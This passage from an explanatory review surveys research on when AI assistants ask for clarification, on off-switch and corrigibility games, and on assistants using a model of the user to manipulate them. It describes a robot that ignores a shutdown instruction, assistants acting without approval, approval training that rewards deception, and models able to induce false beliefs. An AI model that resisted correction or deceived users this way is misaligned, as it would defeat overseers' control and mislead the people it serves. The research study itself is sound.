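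An assistant can't use GOOD's win rates as probabilities when it calculates whether to act, ask or wait. GOOD acts on a set of goals that wins at least 85% of its comparisons, but the best of ten unlikely sets could win every comparison and still have only a 20% chance of being right.

### When language models ask

Language models often notice that a request is ambiguous but don't ask the user to clarify it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" when several films share the character. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions instead, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

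The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent success at recognizing ambiguity came from overusing the label. The prompt also told the models to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Newer models do ask questions during long tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions of simulated office work and found that 72% of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task. In sessions where it asked anything, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions, usually specific ones such as which quarter's data to use. Claude usually asked a single, broader question and got better results. This may mean a few well-chosen questions are better than many, but the models also differ in other ways.

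Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that decides when to ask by weighing costs, as in the report example. Tan, who co-led the work on CLIPS, is one of the authors. The system is called REVOIR, and it works with goals described in ordinary language:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
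2. It drafts possible questions and simulates how the user would answer under each interpretation.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates its scores and estimates how good its best response would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, and asks only if the result is better than acting now.

Many earlier systems instead ask whatever reduces their uncertainty most, even if the answer wouldn't change what they do.

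REVOIR also takes into account that users can correct a mistake without being asked. If the user will notice a wrong edit at once and fix it in two minutes, acting with a 0.81 probability of being right takes 0.38 minutes of the user's time on average, which is less than a question takes. In a question-answering test that allowed corrections, REVOIR relied on them and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method.

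In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

Letting a language model think for longer didn't have the same effect. In the question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question.

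Both tests used simulated users. Human annotators who checked the question-answering test agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Real users may be less patient and may not notice a wrong edit. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only because it leads to another.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to accept correction

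An assistant that is unsure of the user's goal has a reason to let the user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. If the person stops only harmful actions, waiting is never worse than acting. If the robot thinks the action might be either good or harmful, waiting is better than both acting and switching itself off.

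Suppose an assistant could restructure a user's report, with an 81% chance of saving the user ten minutes and a 19% chance of wasting ten. Going ahead saves 8.1 − 1.9 = 6.2 minutes on average. Proposing the change and waiting for an answer saves 8.1 minutes on average, because the user will reject the change if it is wrong.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the user sometimes makes the wrong decision. If the user errs with probability e, whether the change is good or bad, waiting saves 8.1 − 10e minutes, which is better than going ahead only if e is below 0.19. More generally, an assistant with confidence p should wait only if the user's error rate is below 1 − p. If the assistant's confidence is 0.99, the user would have to be right more than 99% of the time for waiting to be better. An overconfident assistant therefore has less reason to ask or to accept correction.

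Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool probably shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn that making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence justifies would make it less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot that leaves its off switch alone must be uncertain about what they want.

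### When that reason fails

The argument depends on the assistant's model being right about what the person could want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on something only the person knows. Because of a sign error in its programming, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so nothing the person says can change the robot's choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. Hard-coding obedience to that instruction solves the problem, except when the robot can avoid situations where the person is able to give the instruction.

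Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring their preferences than by following every order. But in simulations, a robot obeyed too rarely when its model left out something the person cared about. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also suggest checking whether the robot would follow a person's first order. A robot using one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow it, so if it wouldn't, its model is probably missing something.

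Even an accurate model of the user can make an assistant hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A still needs a block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so the robot's odds for A only double. If the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will still think B more likely and will finish the wrong shape. This happens even if it assumes the person is more rational.

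Their solution is for the robot to assume that people choose actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. In this game, the person can then steer the robot to either shape, whatever it believed at first. Critics of such methods point out that people don't always act to inform, so the robot may read too much into an action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption still makes the robot more responsive to the person. Similarly, an editing assistant could treat an undo as a message about its last change rather than one more edit.

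An assistant may also know something the user doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

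| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The user does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant acting in the user's interests can have a good reason to act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

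The assistant could remedy this by telling the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can share everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the user. But giving the user only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the assistant defer less.

Their analysis also assumes that getting the user's approval takes no time. If reviewing a change takes a minute, an assistant that is 95% sure of a ten-minute saving gains only half a minute by waiting, so it will go ahead. For these reasons, some researchers don't want to rely on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in a one-step version of this game, a small set of separate objectives is enough to guarantee that the assistant accepts correction.

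### Using a model of the user against the user

An accurate model of a user can also help someone manipulate them. If an assistant infers that the user wrongly thinks the board has the summary, it can use that inference either to correct the mistake or to exploit it. Language models already have some of the skills needed for manipulation. In the studies described earlier, o1-preview was better than people at persuasion when told what the other party knew and preferred, and GPT-5 could arrange events so that simulated characters formed false beliefs.

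How the assistant uses these skills depends partly on its training. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on people's approval can reward deception, because raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that look good. They argue that assistance games remove this incentive by rewarding the assistant for achieving the person's real goal. But Garber and colleagues cite work showing that even in an assistance game, an assistant can have a reason to interfere with what the person sees. A company could also use the same inferences for other purposes, for example to keep users in the conversation or sell them something.

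An assistant can profile a user without manipulating them. A record that a user often deletes material without checking who has read it would help an assistant ask better questions, but an employer might use the record to judge the user's work. Storing goals and beliefs as explicit variables makes such a record easier for the user to check and correct, but also easier for anyone else who obtains it to read.
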